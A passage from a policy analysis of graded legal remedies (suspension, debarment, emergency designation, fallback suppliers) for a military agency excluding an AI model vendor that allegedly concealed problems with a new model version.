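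This change exposes a drafting problem in Whitesides's amendment. The amendment protects any "domestic source", a term from the Defense Production Act, which defines it by where a company does its work, not by who owns it. Larkfield might therefore keep full protection after the sale if its engineers stayed in the United States.

Proof of concealment makes every remedy available, and suspension is the best one to start with. The messages are specific, the test results corroborate them, and other agencies using Larkfield's models face the same danger. Debarment could follow once Larkfield had answered. Concealment also weakens the measure that worked on the original facts, keeping a frozen copy of the old version, because the Army can no longer assume that version is clean when the people who supplied it have lied about the new one. A second supplier then becomes much more valuable than the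 frozen copy.

### Speed in wartime

The main objection to grading the remedies is that it slows a military down when delay gets people killed. Commanders cannot wait 30 days for a vendor's lawyers, and officials who fear that a court will reject their evidence may leave a dangerous product in place.

Temporary measures deal with most of this. The Army restored Larkfield's old version in a day, without a hearing or a finding. If that were not enough, an official could issue a 90-day emergency designation the same afternoon, notify the vendor within three days, as Whitesides proposes, and hear its reply in the remaining time. The slower steps would decide only whether the exclusion continued. If Hegseth had followed that timetable from 3 March, his final decision would have been due by 1 June. On 3 June, he refused to reconsider, while the Department was still using Claude.

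The answer is weaker when the agency has no earlier version and no second model, because pausing then means doing without a model. An emergency designation would not help, since it would remove the only tool the soldiers had. The Department can avoid this only by paying for a fallback in advance. Contractors' products are also difficult under any of the four remedies, because an order can reach them in a day but the engineering takes months.

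Officials could also abuse the emergency route by declaring a new emergency every 90 days. The scheme allows only one declaration for each set of facts, and a court could enforce that limit without second-guessing military judgement.
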